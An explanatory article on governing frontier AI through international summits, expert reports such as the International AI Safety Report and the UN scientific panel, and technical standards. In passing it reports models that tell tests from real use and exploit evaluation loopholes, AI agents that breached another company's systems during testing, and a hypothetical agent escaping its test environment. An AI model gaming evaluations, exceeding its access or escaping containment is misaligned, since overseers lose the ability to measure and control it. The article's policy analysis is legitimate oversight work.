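# Governing frontier AI through international summits, expert reports and technical standards

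## What summits, expert reports and technical standards are

Since 2023, governments have used international summits, expert reports and technical standards to steer the most capable AI systems while laws lag behind or remain in dispute. At a summit, ministers and company executives agree on texts and make promises. In an expert report, scientists set out what the systems can do and what could go wrong. In a technical standard, members of a standards body specify how to do or measure something. None of the resulting texts or promises is legally binding unless a legislature or regulator adopts it or the parties to a contract include it.

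Summit declarations are easier for governments to endorse because they carry no penalties. China and the United States both endorsed the declarations at Bletchley Park in 2023 and New Delhi in 2026, but they would probably not both have joined a treaty with penalties.

### Which systems count as frontier AI

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models of the day and the agents built on them. An agent is a model connected to tools, such as a web browser, so that it can carry out a task over many steps. Official texts differ on which systems count as frontier AI.

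The UK government's discussion paper for the first summit, *Frontier AI*, covered general-purpose models at least as capable as "today's most advanced models". In late 2023 those were mainly the large language models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude.

A broader definition came in November 2026 from a committee of the World Internet Conference, a Beijing-based organisation of companies, public bodies and researchers. In *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026) include any model at the front of its field, whether "general-purpose or specialized", as well as agents, groups of agents and physical systems such as robots that run on these models. They define the frontier by capability and set no threshold for model size or the computing power used in training.

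Both definitions shift as models improve, but they differ in scope. The British paper explicitly excludes AlphaFold, the Google DeepMind system that predicts the shapes of proteins, because it cannot perform a wide enough variety of tasks. Under the 2026 wording, a model at the front of one specialised domain qualifies, so AlphaFold would count for as long as it stays ahead in protein structure. A developer who wanted to fall outside the definition could still argue otherwise, because Qiao and colleagues add that the core of such systems is "typically" a foundation model with abilities across many tasks.

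The difference between general and specialised systems matters most in biology, where a specialised design tool may carry risks even though it cannot hold a conversation. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) covers more systems than the discussion paper written for the governments there, adding "relevant specific narrow AI that could exhibit capabilities that cause harm". *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Martinet and colleagues, 2025), a memo on how to organise the meetings, also includes specialised systems in its term "advanced AI".

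The word "today's" in the British definition is also ambiguous. If it refers to autumn 2023, many cheap models now count, because they outperform the best models of that year. If it moves with the calendar, a model stops counting once newer ones surpass it, even though it keeps any dangerous abilities it had. Qiao and colleagues openly choose a moving boundary. Such vagueness is more of a problem in a law than in a declaration, because a company has to know whether the law covers it. The EU's AI Act therefore sets a numerical threshold. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk once its training has used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, which anyone with the training records can check.

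### Political, technical and legal force

A report works by changing what its readers believe. After Bletchley, the British government told the UK Parliament that a "State of the Science" report under Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, would summarise what researchers around the world knew about frontier AI. That project became the International AI Safety Report. According to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, it is meant to give policymakers a shared scientific understanding, which stops short of telling them what to do. Authors often state this limit. The British discussion paper carries a notice that it is neither government policy nor the view of the experts who reviewed it, and Qiao and colleagues attach a similar notice to their paper.

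Summits have political force because a government or company that breaks its word damages its reputation, if anyone notices. Their main product is a declaration, a political text that governments endorse and that has no legal force. The wording usually reflects this. At Bletchley the signatories "affirm" and "resolve", and they promise to act "as appropriate". In the New Delhi Declaration (India's Ministry of External Affairs, 2026), they mostly "take note of" items, including a charter on access to AI that they describe as "voluntary and non-binding".

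Even a text without legal force can require official negotiation and approval. Before the 2025 Paris summit, the European Commission classed the planned statement as a "non-binding instrument". According to the Council of the European Union's *Endorsement of the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial intelligence* (2025), the Commission still obtained the Council's authorisation to negotiate, then took drafts to national delegations three times in January, and finally asked member states to approve the final version.

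Companies also make promises at summits. At Seoul in 2024, 16 of them promised to publish safety frameworks, which are policies for finding, measuring and limiting severe risks from their models. They also promised to "not develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep its risks below thresholds set in advance. This was a voluntary commitment, made publicly but not enforceable as such in court. In the UK government's press release, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), Bengio welcomed the commitment but added that it "will obviously have to be accompanied by other regulatory measures".

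A technical standard has to be exact enough for two laboratories to follow it separately and get comparable results. A declaration can be much looser, as when the Bletchley text calls for "appropriate evaluation metrics" without defining them. Once buyers, auditors and testers all use the same standard, a company that departs from it has to explain why to each of them. It may well comply for that reason alone, even if no law requires it.

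Legal force comes from outside the text, and it can arrive by several routes:

- A legislature writes a duty into law and accepts a standard as one way of meeting it. The EU does this with harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request to support a particular law. Once the EU's Official Journal cites such a standard, whoever follows it gets a presumption of conformity: authorities take it that the company meets the matching legal duty.
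- A buyer puts the standard into a contract. If a health ministry requires its supplier to hold a certificate, a lapse is a breach of contract, and a court will hear the case.
- A regulator with general powers, over product safety for instance, uses a standard or a company's own published promise as evidence of what a careful developer does.

In all of these cases, the duty comes from the law, the contract or the regulator's powers. The EU's harmonised standards, for instance, remain optional, and a company may prove another way that it meets the duty. Rule-makers can also adopt only part of a voluntary document. Velasco and colleagues credit the summit commitments with giving the drafters of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI something to build on, though the companies at Seoul had not agreed to any European rule.

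### The bodies involved

- AI safety institutes are government bodies that test advanced models and study their risks. Britain launched the first in 2023 and now calls it the AI Security Institute; its American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the standards agency NIST.
- The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, or the Network, links such institutes in Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the UK and the US, but not in China or India. It began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and changed its name in December 2025, as the UK government announced in *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. Its first guidance for outside evaluators, which the UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best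 practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes, is advice from institutes and not a technical standard.
- ISO, the International Organization for Standardization, and IEC, the International Electrotechnical Commission, write voluntary standards for worldwide use. Their members are national standards bodies and committees, and the two run a joint committee on AI.
- CEN and CENELEC are the European counterparts of ISO and IEC. They write the harmonised standards that support EU laws, including the AI Act.
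- The OECD is an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries. It adopted principles for AI in 2019, which are not legally binding, and it collects evidence on national policies.
- The UN Panel, in full the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, consists of 40 experts whom the UN General Assembly appointed. It assesses evidence for all UN members and has no power to make rules.

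### The summits so far

Four summits have taken place. The fifth is planned for Geneva in 2027, and the Swiss Federal Office of Communications' *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) gives its dates and theme. The United Arab Emirates is expected to host the next one in 2028, according to Digital Watch's *Geneva to host 2027 global AI summit* (2026).

| Summit | Date | Host | One outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
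| AI Safety Summit, Bletchley Park | 1–2 November 2023 | United Kingdom | Bletchley Declaration on frontier AI risks |
| AI Seoul Summit | 21–22 May 2024 | South Korea and United Kingdom | Frontier AI Safety Commitments, initially from 16 companies |
| AI Action Summit, Paris | 10–11 February 2025 | France, with India as co-chair | Statement on inclusive and sustainable AI, without the US and UK |
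| AI Impact Summit, New Delhi | 18–19 February 2026 | India | New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact |
| Geneva AI Summit | 21–22 June 2027 (planned) | Switzerland | None yet; the theme is "Bridging Innovation and Trust" |

Support for each summit's main government text has varied widely. At Bletchley, 28 countries and the EU endorsed it. At Seoul, ten countries and the EU endorsed the leaders' declaration, according to the Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). In Paris, Business Standard (2025) counted 58 countries plus the EU and the African Union.

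The number of endorsers of the New Delhi Declaration depends on the date of the count, so any quoted total should include that date. Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) reported 88 countries and international organisations. The Indian foreign ministry's list has 92 names: 90 countries, the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency. A longer list does not mean stronger agreement on frontier risks, because the summits' subject had changed. The Paris agenda already included the future of work, innovation and culture, and the New Delhi text deals largely with access to AI and its economic benefits.

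### From a warning to a legal duty: an invented example

Ministers at the Seoul summit gave help with acquiring chemical or biological weapons as an example of a severe risk, according to Freshfields' *Seoul Summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI*. Suppose experts warn in a report that new models have begun to help untrained people with laboratory work on dangerous viruses. They have only a few small trials to go on, and they rate the evidence as thin. Ministers read the report and worry, but nobody has to do anything yet.

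An AI safety institute runs an evaluation, a structured test of what the model can do. It recruits 80 science graduates with no experience of virology and sets them a harmless procedure that calls for similar skills. Forty may use the model and the internet, and the other forty may use only the internet. In the first group 14 people succeed (35%), and in the second 8 do (20%), so the model seems to raise the success rate by 15 percentage points. But because the groups are small, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −4 to +34 points, which is consistent with either no effect or a very large one.

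The developer has published a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability at which it must add safeguards or stop. If a model raises novices' success by more than 5 points, the company will hold it back until stronger safeguards are ready. Because the institute's interval includes zero, managers conclude that nobody has shown the model to exceed the threshold. A rival firm with the same threshold uses a multiple-choice quiz instead and announces that its model passed. Each company has kept its promise as it interprets it, but outsiders cannot compare the two results.

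A standards committee can fix much of this, although both companies remain free to ignore its standard. Its members decide who counts as a novice, which tools each group gets, how hard the testers must try to draw out the model's abilities, and how many people the test needs. With 400 people in each group and the same success rates, the interval narrows to roughly 9 to 21 points, well clear of the threshold. The members also decide how to treat an unclear result. They might require a developer to assume the model has crossed the threshold unless the whole interval lies below it. Under that rule, the institute's first small test would have been enough to hold the model back.

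Then a parliament passes a law that bans anyone from releasing a model above the threshold without safeguards that the regulator has approved. The regulator accepts a test run to the standard as proof. The developer can no longer avoid the requirement by editing its own policy, and it faces a fine if it breaks the law. The standard specifies how to measure the extra success that a model gives to novices, but legislators must decide how much of it a society should accept. If they copy the 5 points, they make one company's judgement legally binding.

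Few countries could currently complete these later steps. Qiao and colleagues examined 24 countries using public information up to August 2026. They found that most had relatively well-prepared institutions but were weaker in technical evaluation, verification and accountability. Fewer than 30% had relatively stable arrangements for controlling deployment or reporting incidents.

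## Setting up an expert report for governments

The invented example began with experts who warned ministers on thin evidence. Whether ministers act on such a warning depends partly on how the report behind it was produced. The report's sponsors must decide who gives the mandate, what the report covers, who writes it, who comments on drafts, who approves the text and how often to publish a new edition.

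The table compares three reports on AI with those of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which the UN established in 1988. United Nations University (2025) notes that diplomats and scholars often judge the UN Panel against the IPCC.

| Decision | UK discussion paper, October 2023 | International AI Safety Report | UN Panel | IPCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mandate | UK government | Countries at the Bletchley summit | UN General Assembly | UN |
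| Scope | Frontier AI: capabilities and risks | General-purpose AI; since 2026, mainly "emerging risks" | Opportunities, risks and impacts of non-military AI | Climate science, impacts and mitigation |
| Authors | The government | A chair and a team of over 30 writers | 40 members in a personal capacity | Experts whom a bureau selects from nominations |
| Comments | Eight named experts | Government nominees, senior advisers, companies and civil society | Mostly the members themselves so far | Outside experts and governments, in several rounds |
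| Final say | The government, without adopting the paper as policy | The chair and writers | The members, by broad consensus | Governments approve the summary |
| Frequency | Once | About once a year, plus short updates | Once a year, plus thematic briefs | Every six to seven years |

### Mandate and scope

A single government can commission a report quickly because it needs nobody else's agreement. The UK government prepared *Capabilities and risks from frontier AI* (2023) as background for the Bletchley summit. However, other governments had no part in producing the paper, so they had little reason to treat its findings as their own.

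The UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023) records that the countries at the summit agreed to support an "international, independent and inclusive" report on the state of the science. That agreement is the mandate of the International AI Safety Report. A summit has no permanent staff, so the report's secretariat is run by staff at the UK AI Security Institute and at Mila, a research institute in Quebec that Bengio founded.

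The UN Panel has the most formal mandate of the three. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025), a resolution that member states adopted by consensus, calls for one summary report a year and for thematic briefs when the Panel sees a need. It provides little funding. The UN Secretariat must support the Panel "within existing resources", and the rest comes from voluntary contributions that donors must make public. Members serve for three years, but the Assembly may reconsider the whole arrangement in a review that begins in 2027.

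A report's scope depends partly on what other reports already cover. The 2025 edition of the Safety Report covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects as well as severe risks. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) narrowed the focus to risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities, partly because the UN Panel was taking on the broader questions. Neither the UN Panel nor the report by Qiao and colleagues for the World Internet Conference assesses military uses, so a government that wants an international assessment of AI in weapons will have to commission one separately.

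A broad scope also invites complaints about balance. In June 2026 the Panel's co-chairs, Bengio and the Philippine journalist Maria Ressa, briefed the General Assembly, and India's delegate asked them to give opportunities as much attention as risks (UN transcript, *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing*, 2026). A month later Tucker, Dignum and colleagues objected in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* (2026) that the Panel had put frontier AI and catastrophic risk ahead of the harms that existing systems already cause. Without accusing anyone of bad faith, they complained that the Panel had never explained how it chose and ranked its topics. A sponsor can avoid that complaint by publishing the method before drafting starts.

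### Authors, reviewers and the final say

The government kept control of the text of the 2023 paper. Eight experts commented on it, including Bengio, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan and the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. According to the acknowledgements, they "only provided comments for consideration", and readers cannot tell which comments officials accepted.

The Safety Report moves control of the text from officials to scientists. Outside specialists read early drafts of each part. The writers then send a consolidated draft to senior advisers, companies, civil society groups and an advisory panel of government nominees. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI all reviewed the 2026 edition. The writers use comments "where appropriate", and Bengio is ultimately responsible for the report. Governments can therefore point out errors before publication but cannot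 remove findings they dislike.

Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2026) count nominees from 29 countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD in *International AI Safety Report 2026*. The countries include China and India but not the United States, home to most of the leading developers.

The Secretary-General held an open call for members of the UN Panel for about five weeks in autumn 2025 and received more than 2,600 applications from over 140 countries, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *FAQ*. He proposed 40 names, and the Assembly appointed them. No more than two members may share a nationality or an affiliation, and UN employees are not eligible.

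The members divided themselves into seven working groups, one for each broad topic. Every member could read the other groups' drafts and attend their meetings, and a small editorial group with volunteers from each working group made urgent decisions. At the end, each member read the whole text and chose "go" or "no-go". Bengio told the Assembly that the Panel would have recorded any member's objection at the end of the report, but that no member could have blocked publication. Nobody formally objected. In its report, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) describes its findings as a "broad consensus" and adds that no member has to endorse every point. The Panel has postponed wider consultation with outside experts.

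IPCC authors also seek agreement through discussion rather than by voting. Where they cannot agree, they describe the uncertainty in standard terms that correspond to fixed ranges of probability (Bommasani, 2025, *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*). The main difference is that governments then approve the Summary for Policymakers line by line. This makes it hard for a government to dismiss the summary later, but it also lets governments hold out for weaker wording.

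The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) proposed one compromise between these designs, in which a council of member states could amend the experts' report, but only with a two-thirds majority for each amendment. The council would aim for consensus on the final text and, failing that, decide by a two-thirds vote. A single government that objected could then delay very little, but a large bloc could still rewrite a finding.

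Sponsors should also check how much the reports' contributors overlap. Bengio commented on the British paper, chairs the Safety Report and co-chairs the UN Panel. Two of the Panel's other members, Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf, are senior advisers to the Safety Report. Such people bring experience, but agreement between two reports is weaker evidence when the same people worked on both.

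### Speed against depth of review

The IPCC takes six to seven years to complete an assessment cycle. Its counterpart for biodiversity, the Intergovernmental Science-Policy Platform on Biodiversity and Ecosystem Services (IPBES), takes three. In *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, Oweke calls these cycles "infamously long" but credits them with giving reviewers time to examine drafts thoroughly.

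AI changes too fast for a schedule like the IPCC's. The UN Panel cites a study in which the length of certain software tasks that leading systems can complete doubled every four to seven months. At that pace, the tasks become three to eight times longer within a year. Over six years, even the slower rate would make them more than a thousand times longer. The trend may not last that long, but an assessment on that schedule would still describe systems that most people had stopped using.

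The Safety Report's team deals with this by publishing smaller reports as well as full editions. An interim version, Bengio's *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (2024), appeared in May 2024, and the first full edition, Bengio's *International AI Safety Report* (2025), in January 2025. By autumn the team judged that parts of it needed updating. Bengio, Clare and colleagues' *International AI Safety Report 2025: First Key Update* (2025) covered capabilities in October, and their *Second Key Update* (2025) covered safeguards and risk management in November. The second full edition followed in February 2026.

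The UN Panel had to work faster still. The Assembly appointed its members in February 2026, they first met on 3 March, and they published on 1 July, in time for the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance. They held one three-day meeting in person, in Madrid, and more than 60 online. They called the report preliminary because of the short schedule. Ressa told the Assembly that they had had roughly a month to debate the substance, and that a text on which 40 scientists must agree tends towards the middle of their views. She described the report as "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling". If she is right, a government that reads only the agreed findings will underestimate how worried some of the members are.

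Thematic briefs are quicker still but, as Oweke points out, receive less scientific scrutiny than the annual report. The Panel issued its first on 21 September 2026, about AI agents that had breached another company's systems that summer while OpenAI was testing them. *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026), the press release for the brief, describes it as an "advance unedited version" and mentions that world leaders were then gathering in New York. A minister who needed advice that week was better off with an unedited brief than with nothing. For a decision that can wait, the next annual report will have had more review, and it is due for the second Global Dialogue in May 2027, according to the web page for the Panel's *Preliminary Report*.

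### Why the reports recommend no policies

Neither the Safety Report nor the UN Panel's report prescribes policy to governments. The Panel is legally barred from doing so because the General Assembly asked for reports that are "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". Several delegations nevertheless asked for more direct guidance. Uruguay's delegate, speaking for the Group of 77 and China, the bloc of 134 developing countries, asked whether the report would contain "concrete and actionable recommendations". India's delegate, however, warned the Panel against policy prescription.

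Bengio replied that governments have to weigh their own preferences and values, and that the Global Dialogue is the place to do it. A panel that did this for them would soon become politicised and would find it hard to stick to the evidence. Suppose tests show that a safeguard stops 90 of 100 attempts at misuse but also blocks 5 of 100 legitimate requests from researchers. Scientists can measure both rates, but competent scientists may disagree about how many blocked requests are worth accepting to prevent one misuse, and they have no more authority than voters to decide that.

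The restriction also makes recruiting advisers easier. Nominees of China, Ukraine, the EU and Saudi Arabia can all advise on the Safety Report because its text commits none of their governments to any rule. Drawing lessons from earlier scientific bodies on subjects such as nuclear energy and biodiversity, United Nations University advised the new Panel to avoid prescribing policy but to make its findings directly usable in decisions.

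The second half of that advice is harder to follow. The EU's delegate asked how the Panel would tell governments when the evidence clearly called for a response. Bengio answered that experts can explain what is at stake, because some risks are manageable and others are very grave, and leave the decision to governments. Sponsors who want a usable report can also ask authors to compare specific options without choosing between them, for example by setting out how much each of three safeguards reduces a risk and what it costs.

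Leaving out recommendations does not make a text neutral. In *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, Salvaggio (2026) compares the Panel's definition of AI with earlier ones from the OECD and the EU. He argues that each revision has made the people who design and train AI systems less visible, and that policymakers who adopt the wording will find it harder to hold those people responsible. He also quotes a passage in which the Panel itself traces harm mainly to "design and deployment decisions". His criticism is of the definition, which officials are more likely to copy than that passage, on page 38.

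### Political legitimacy against independence

Governments are more likely to use a report if they helped to choose its questions and authors. But the more they take part, the more readers will suspect that they also influenced the answers. At the IPCC and IPBES, all member states meet in a plenary that sets the rules, while scientists assess the evidence. The negotiators of the UN Panel could not agree to divide the work this way.

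In March 2025 the Group of 77 (2025), a bloc of developing countries, called for a plenary of government representatives and a bureau elected by member states, with independent scientists in the working groups. It "strongly" rejected the selection committee that the negotiations' facilitators had proposed in a UN (2025) paper the month before. Oweke, who negotiated for the bloc, describes its aim as a "tenuous link" through which governments could give administrative guidance and have more say in nominations, but the March statement went much further. According to Oweke, Global North countries "fervently opposed" any channel for government influence.

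The drafts swung between these positions:

- In March 2025 the facilitators proposed 20 experts whom the Secretary-General would appoint, alongside an advisory committee of 40 whom the General Assembly would elect. CADE, a civil society project on digital policy, summarised the text in CADE's *Zero draft resolution for Scientific Panel on AI*.
- In May they replaced this with a single panel of 40, a committee to appoint it, and a new plenary of governments that would meet twice a year (CADE's *Revised draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI*).
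- In June they dropped both the plenary and the appointment committee and let the Secretary-General propose a list, as CADE's *Second revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* explains.

The Assembly adopted the June draft largely unchanged in August. Developing countries lost their plenary, and civil society groups lost the appointment committee they had welcomed. Global Partners Digital (2025), a human rights organisation, called the June draft a "clear regression". Negotiators did tighten one rule before adoption. They had only encouraged candidates to disclose conflicts of interest in the June text (UN, 2025), but in the final resolution they made disclosure compulsory, both at nomination and throughout a member's term.

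Governments left out almost everything else about procedure. Oweke explains that they adopted a vague resolution because they could not agree on a detailed one. At the IPCC and IPBES, the plenary decides how authors prepare reports and handle conflicts of interest. The UN Panel's co-chairs and vice-chairs had to work out such rules themselves, with little guidance, when the first report was already due.

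Everyone agreed on keeping technology companies at a distance. Yet Oweke counts four members whose main job is at a large US technology firm. The limit of two members per affiliation did not prevent this because it applies to each company separately. Four of 40 members cannot impose a conclusion, but they help choose the evidence and wording about products their employers sell.

#### The vote on the members

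The General Assembly usually makes such appointments without a vote, but the United States requested one in February 2026. According to the UN's account of the meeting, the American delegate called the Panel and the Global Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". The Assembly approved the list by 117 votes to 2. The United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. The Inquirer reported that American allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, as did Russia and China. The Group of 77 and Mexico regretted that a vote had been held.

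Ukraine supported the Panel but objected to the expert whom Russia had nominated, citing the expert's links to Russian institutions, including a leading state-owned bank. Britain voted for the list and urged the members to agree on and publish procedures for writing reports, using evidence and handling differences of opinion. Better rules could address Ukraine's and Britain's concerns, but they would not satisfy the United States, which objects to the UN doing this work at all.

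#### Criticism after the first report, and the replies

Tucker and colleagues looked for such procedures in the preliminary report and found none. The Panel named its donors: the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain, and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private fund with roots in technology wealth. It gave no amounts or conditions, and it published no declarations of individual members' interests. Tucker and colleagues stress that this is not evidence that anyone has captured the Panel. One of those colleagues, Virginia Dignum, sat on the UN advisory body that recommended creating the Panel. In September, *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties* (Ahmed, 2026) reported that the Panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic.

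Ressa had already defended the Panel's independence in June, when the EU's delegate asked about members with ties to technology companies. She distinguished widespread interest in the Panel's work, which she called healthy, from interference. She listed the safeguards: members keep their disclosures up to date, support staff have narrow roles, and few people can see documents or attend meetings. As UN "experts on mission", members have also promised not to take instructions from any government. The drafting staff answer to the Panel on substance, although the secretariat belongs to a UN office with its own policy agenda.

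These replies settle some of the questions. Tucker and colleagues wondered whether governments might filter the text as they do at the IPCC, but the UN neither reviews nor approves the findings. Disclosure is still a problem because members declare their interests internally, where outsiders cannot check the declarations. The European Medicines Agency publishes its experts' declarations in a searchable database, and the World Health Organization discloses interests before meetings and reports. The IPCC keeps individual forms confidential but has a standing committee to review them. Tucker and colleagues call for full public declarations and a similar committee, with rules on when a member must step aside. They would also pool donors' money so that nobody could link a particular government to a particular output. They think these changes are up to the member states and the UN Secretariat,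 but that the Panel could publish its rules on disagreement by itself.

### Other possible sponsors

Some of these difficulties come from having governments as sponsors. Bommasani, who also belongs to the Safety Report's writing group, proposes that the research community take on part of the work through NeurIPS, the leading academic conference on AI. He distinguishes producing evidence, which thousands of researchers do, from synthesising it, which he thinks the Safety Report does best. Writing before the UN Panel existed, he thought nobody was yet doing a third job, bringing scientists together to establish what they agree on.

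He favors NeurIPS for its size and reputation. More than 16,000 people attended in person in 2024, so a process there could include far more scientists than any panel of 40. He considers the AI summits too political for the purpose, and contrasts Vice President Kamala Harris, who spoke in 2023 of addressing "the full spectrum of AI risk", with Vice President J.D. Vance, who said in 2025 that he had not come to talk about AI safety. He would borrow the IPCC's open nominations, repeated discussion in place of votes, and published record of dissent.

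Industry's involvement is the weak point of the plan, as Bommasani acknowledges. AI companies send many of the participants, hold places in the conference's leadership and provide much of its funding. He believes the organisers can manage this as they manage conflicts of interest in reviewing papers. But they can easily give a paper to another reviewer, and they have no similar remedy when the companies that fund the conference have a stake in the policy question. NeurIPS also has no formal link to any government, so someone would need to present even a well-founded consensus to ministers.

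Qiao and colleagues' November 2026 report for the World Internet Conference is meant to be the first in an annual series, and it includes an assessment of how prepared 24 countries are. The writing group came from Chinese institutions and the conference's staff, though one of the three co-leads, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, works at the University of Cambridge. The contributors included the British Standards Institution, UNESCO's regional office for East Asia, and the developers Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, Huawei and MiniMax. Developers have a smaller role in the Safety Report, where they only review drafts.

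The new series also comes closer to giving advice. Its first report proposes five areas for joint action, including comparable safety evaluations and shared incident reporting. Governments that distrust a Beijing-based sponsor may discount those proposals, but they can still learn from the report which forms of cooperation Chinese researchers and companies will publicly support. Another co-lead, Zeng Yi, was China's nominee to the advisory panel of the first Safety Report, so the two groups already know each other's methods.

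## Writing findings when the evidence is incomplete

Report authors, whoever their sponsor, have to describe systems that few outsiders can inspect and harms that may never happen. A minister may mistake a projection for a measurement and regulate a danger that never arrives, or take "no evidence of harm" as reassurance when nobody has looked. Authors can prevent many of these misreadings by labelling each finding as an observation, an inference or a forecast.

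### Observations, inferences, forecasts and disagreements

An observation should include enough detail for readers to judge how widely it applies. In the 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report, Bengio and colleagues write that in one competition "an AI agent identified 77% of the vulnerabilities present in real software". Naming the competition as the source shows that the result covers only the software in that contest. The same report states that leading systems in 2025 could complete software tasks that take people 2.5 hours, but only in half of their attempts. At an 80% success rate, the limit was 20 to 30 minutes. An official who quoted only the longer figure would leave out that the systems failed in half of their attempts at tasks of that length.

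Writers should also say whether somebody measured an effect or only asked people about it. In one study in the Safety Report, experienced programmers believed that AI was making them more productive, although it slowed them down by 19% on complex tasks. Many other studies have found real gains, so this result does not settle whether AI helps programmers, but it does show that their impressions can be wrong.

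Readers can check an inference most easily when it appears beside the observation behind it. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations. They infer from this that "dangerous capabilities could go undetected before deployment." A reader can accept the observation and still question how often dangerous capabilities will go undetected.

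The UN Panel's July 2026 report draws a shakier inference about jobs. Employment of American workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI has fallen by roughly 15% relative to other workers, while Danish data show almost no effect. The Panel takes this contrast as evidence that the same technology has different effects under different institutions. That may be right, but the passage gives an age group only for the Americans. If the Danish figures cover workers of all ages, some of the contrast may come from the difference in age.

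A forecast needs a date, a probability and a way to tell whether it came true. The Safety Report includes one about FrontierMath, a set of unpublished mathematics problems. Experts gave an even chance that AI would solve 55% of its undergraduate-level problems by 2027 and 75% by 2030. Within months, the UN Panel put the best score at 88%. The forecast and the score may cover different selections of problems, but the experts were almost certainly too cautious, and readers can see this because the forecast gave numbers and dates. The Panel's forecast about AI agents is harder to check. It writes that if current trends continue, agents "will soon complete tasks that currently take human programmers days or weeks". The condition is useful, but "soon" could mean next spring or 2029.

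Reports should also give numbers for disagreement where they exist. In a pilot study that Bengio and colleagues describe, forecasters estimated the chance that AI progress would speed up enough to fit six years' worth into two. The median answer was 20% among experts in forecasting AI and 8% among "superforecasters", people with a strong record of predicting all kinds of events. The superforecasters' estimate rose to 18% when they assumed that AI could outperform human researchers on month-long projects. These figures let readers see how far apart the groups are and what kind of evidence would change their minds. By contrast, the UK government's 2023 discussion paper said that "many experts" thought loss of control very unlikely and "many experts" were concerned about it. Readers can't tell from this whether opinion was split evenly or 95 to 5.

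Some evidence exists but is not public. METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models, faced this problem when it studied how far AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. It concluded that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Before publication, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) includes a table of the important evidence the assessors could and could not discuss, and states that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations. Readers still have to take METR's word for a good deal, but they know where they are doing so. Government reports whose authors see confidential company data could include the same kind of table.

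### The evidence dilemma

Policymakers often have to decide before this kind of uncertainty clears up. Both the Safety Report and the UN Panel's report call the problem the evidence dilemma. The argument has four premises:

- AI systems change faster than researchers can collect and assess evidence about their effects.
- If a government acts on thin evidence, it may adopt measures that do not work or that do harm.
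- If it waits for conclusive evidence, people remain exposed in the meantime, and some of the damage may be permanent.
- The government cannot get good evidence much sooner than it otherwise would.

So a government risks a serious mistake no matter when it acts. Bengio and colleagues state the first three premises more or less openly. They don't state the last one, but the conclusion depends on it, because a government that could get good evidence quickly would do so.

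The argument is stronger for some risks than for others. Bengio and colleagues consider the evidence robust for harms from AI-generated media and for cybersecurity vulnerabilities. For risks from future capabilities, they have to rely on modelling, laboratory studies and theory. A government that puts off rules on sexual deepfakes therefore cannot use the evidence dilemma to justify the delay, even though nobody has good figures on how common they are. Waiting is also riskier when people can download a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. A company can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, but nobody can recall downloaded copies.

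The unstated premise is the weakest of the four because governments can pay for better evidence. The UN Panel suggests building harder tests in which models carry out real tasks, studying what happens inside models, and monitoring systems after release through incident reports and anonymised usage data. It calls the dilemma "serious but not insurmountable". These measures are easier to reverse than a ban if the danger turns out to be small, but they cost money, and the Panel notes that few organisations have invested enough in measurement.

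#### The risk of fixing bad rules in place

Critics of early action worry that governments will be stuck with rules they wrote when they understood little. Bengio and colleagues also warn against "entrenching ineffective interventions". The EU's threshold of 10²⁵ floating-point operations shows how this could happen. One study in the Safety Report estimates that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance falls by a factor of about three each year, although the true factor could be anywhere between two and six. At a factor of three, a model that needs 10²⁵ operations today could be matched two years later with about 1.1 × 10²⁴. The later model would have the same abilities but fall well below the threshold, unless officials kept lowering it. Companies would have built their compliance work around the old figure and might resist a change.

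One reply is that legislators can decide now what a company must do, but have the duty apply only after a specified event, such as a test result above a capability threshold. For instance, a law could require outside experts to inspect a developer's test environment as soon as one of the developer's agents breaks out of it. If no agent ever does, the rule places almost no burden on developers. Legislators can also debate the duty before a particular company has a finished product to defend. In a foreword to the Safety Report, India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, lists such "if-then" commitments among the practical ways to reduce severe failures.

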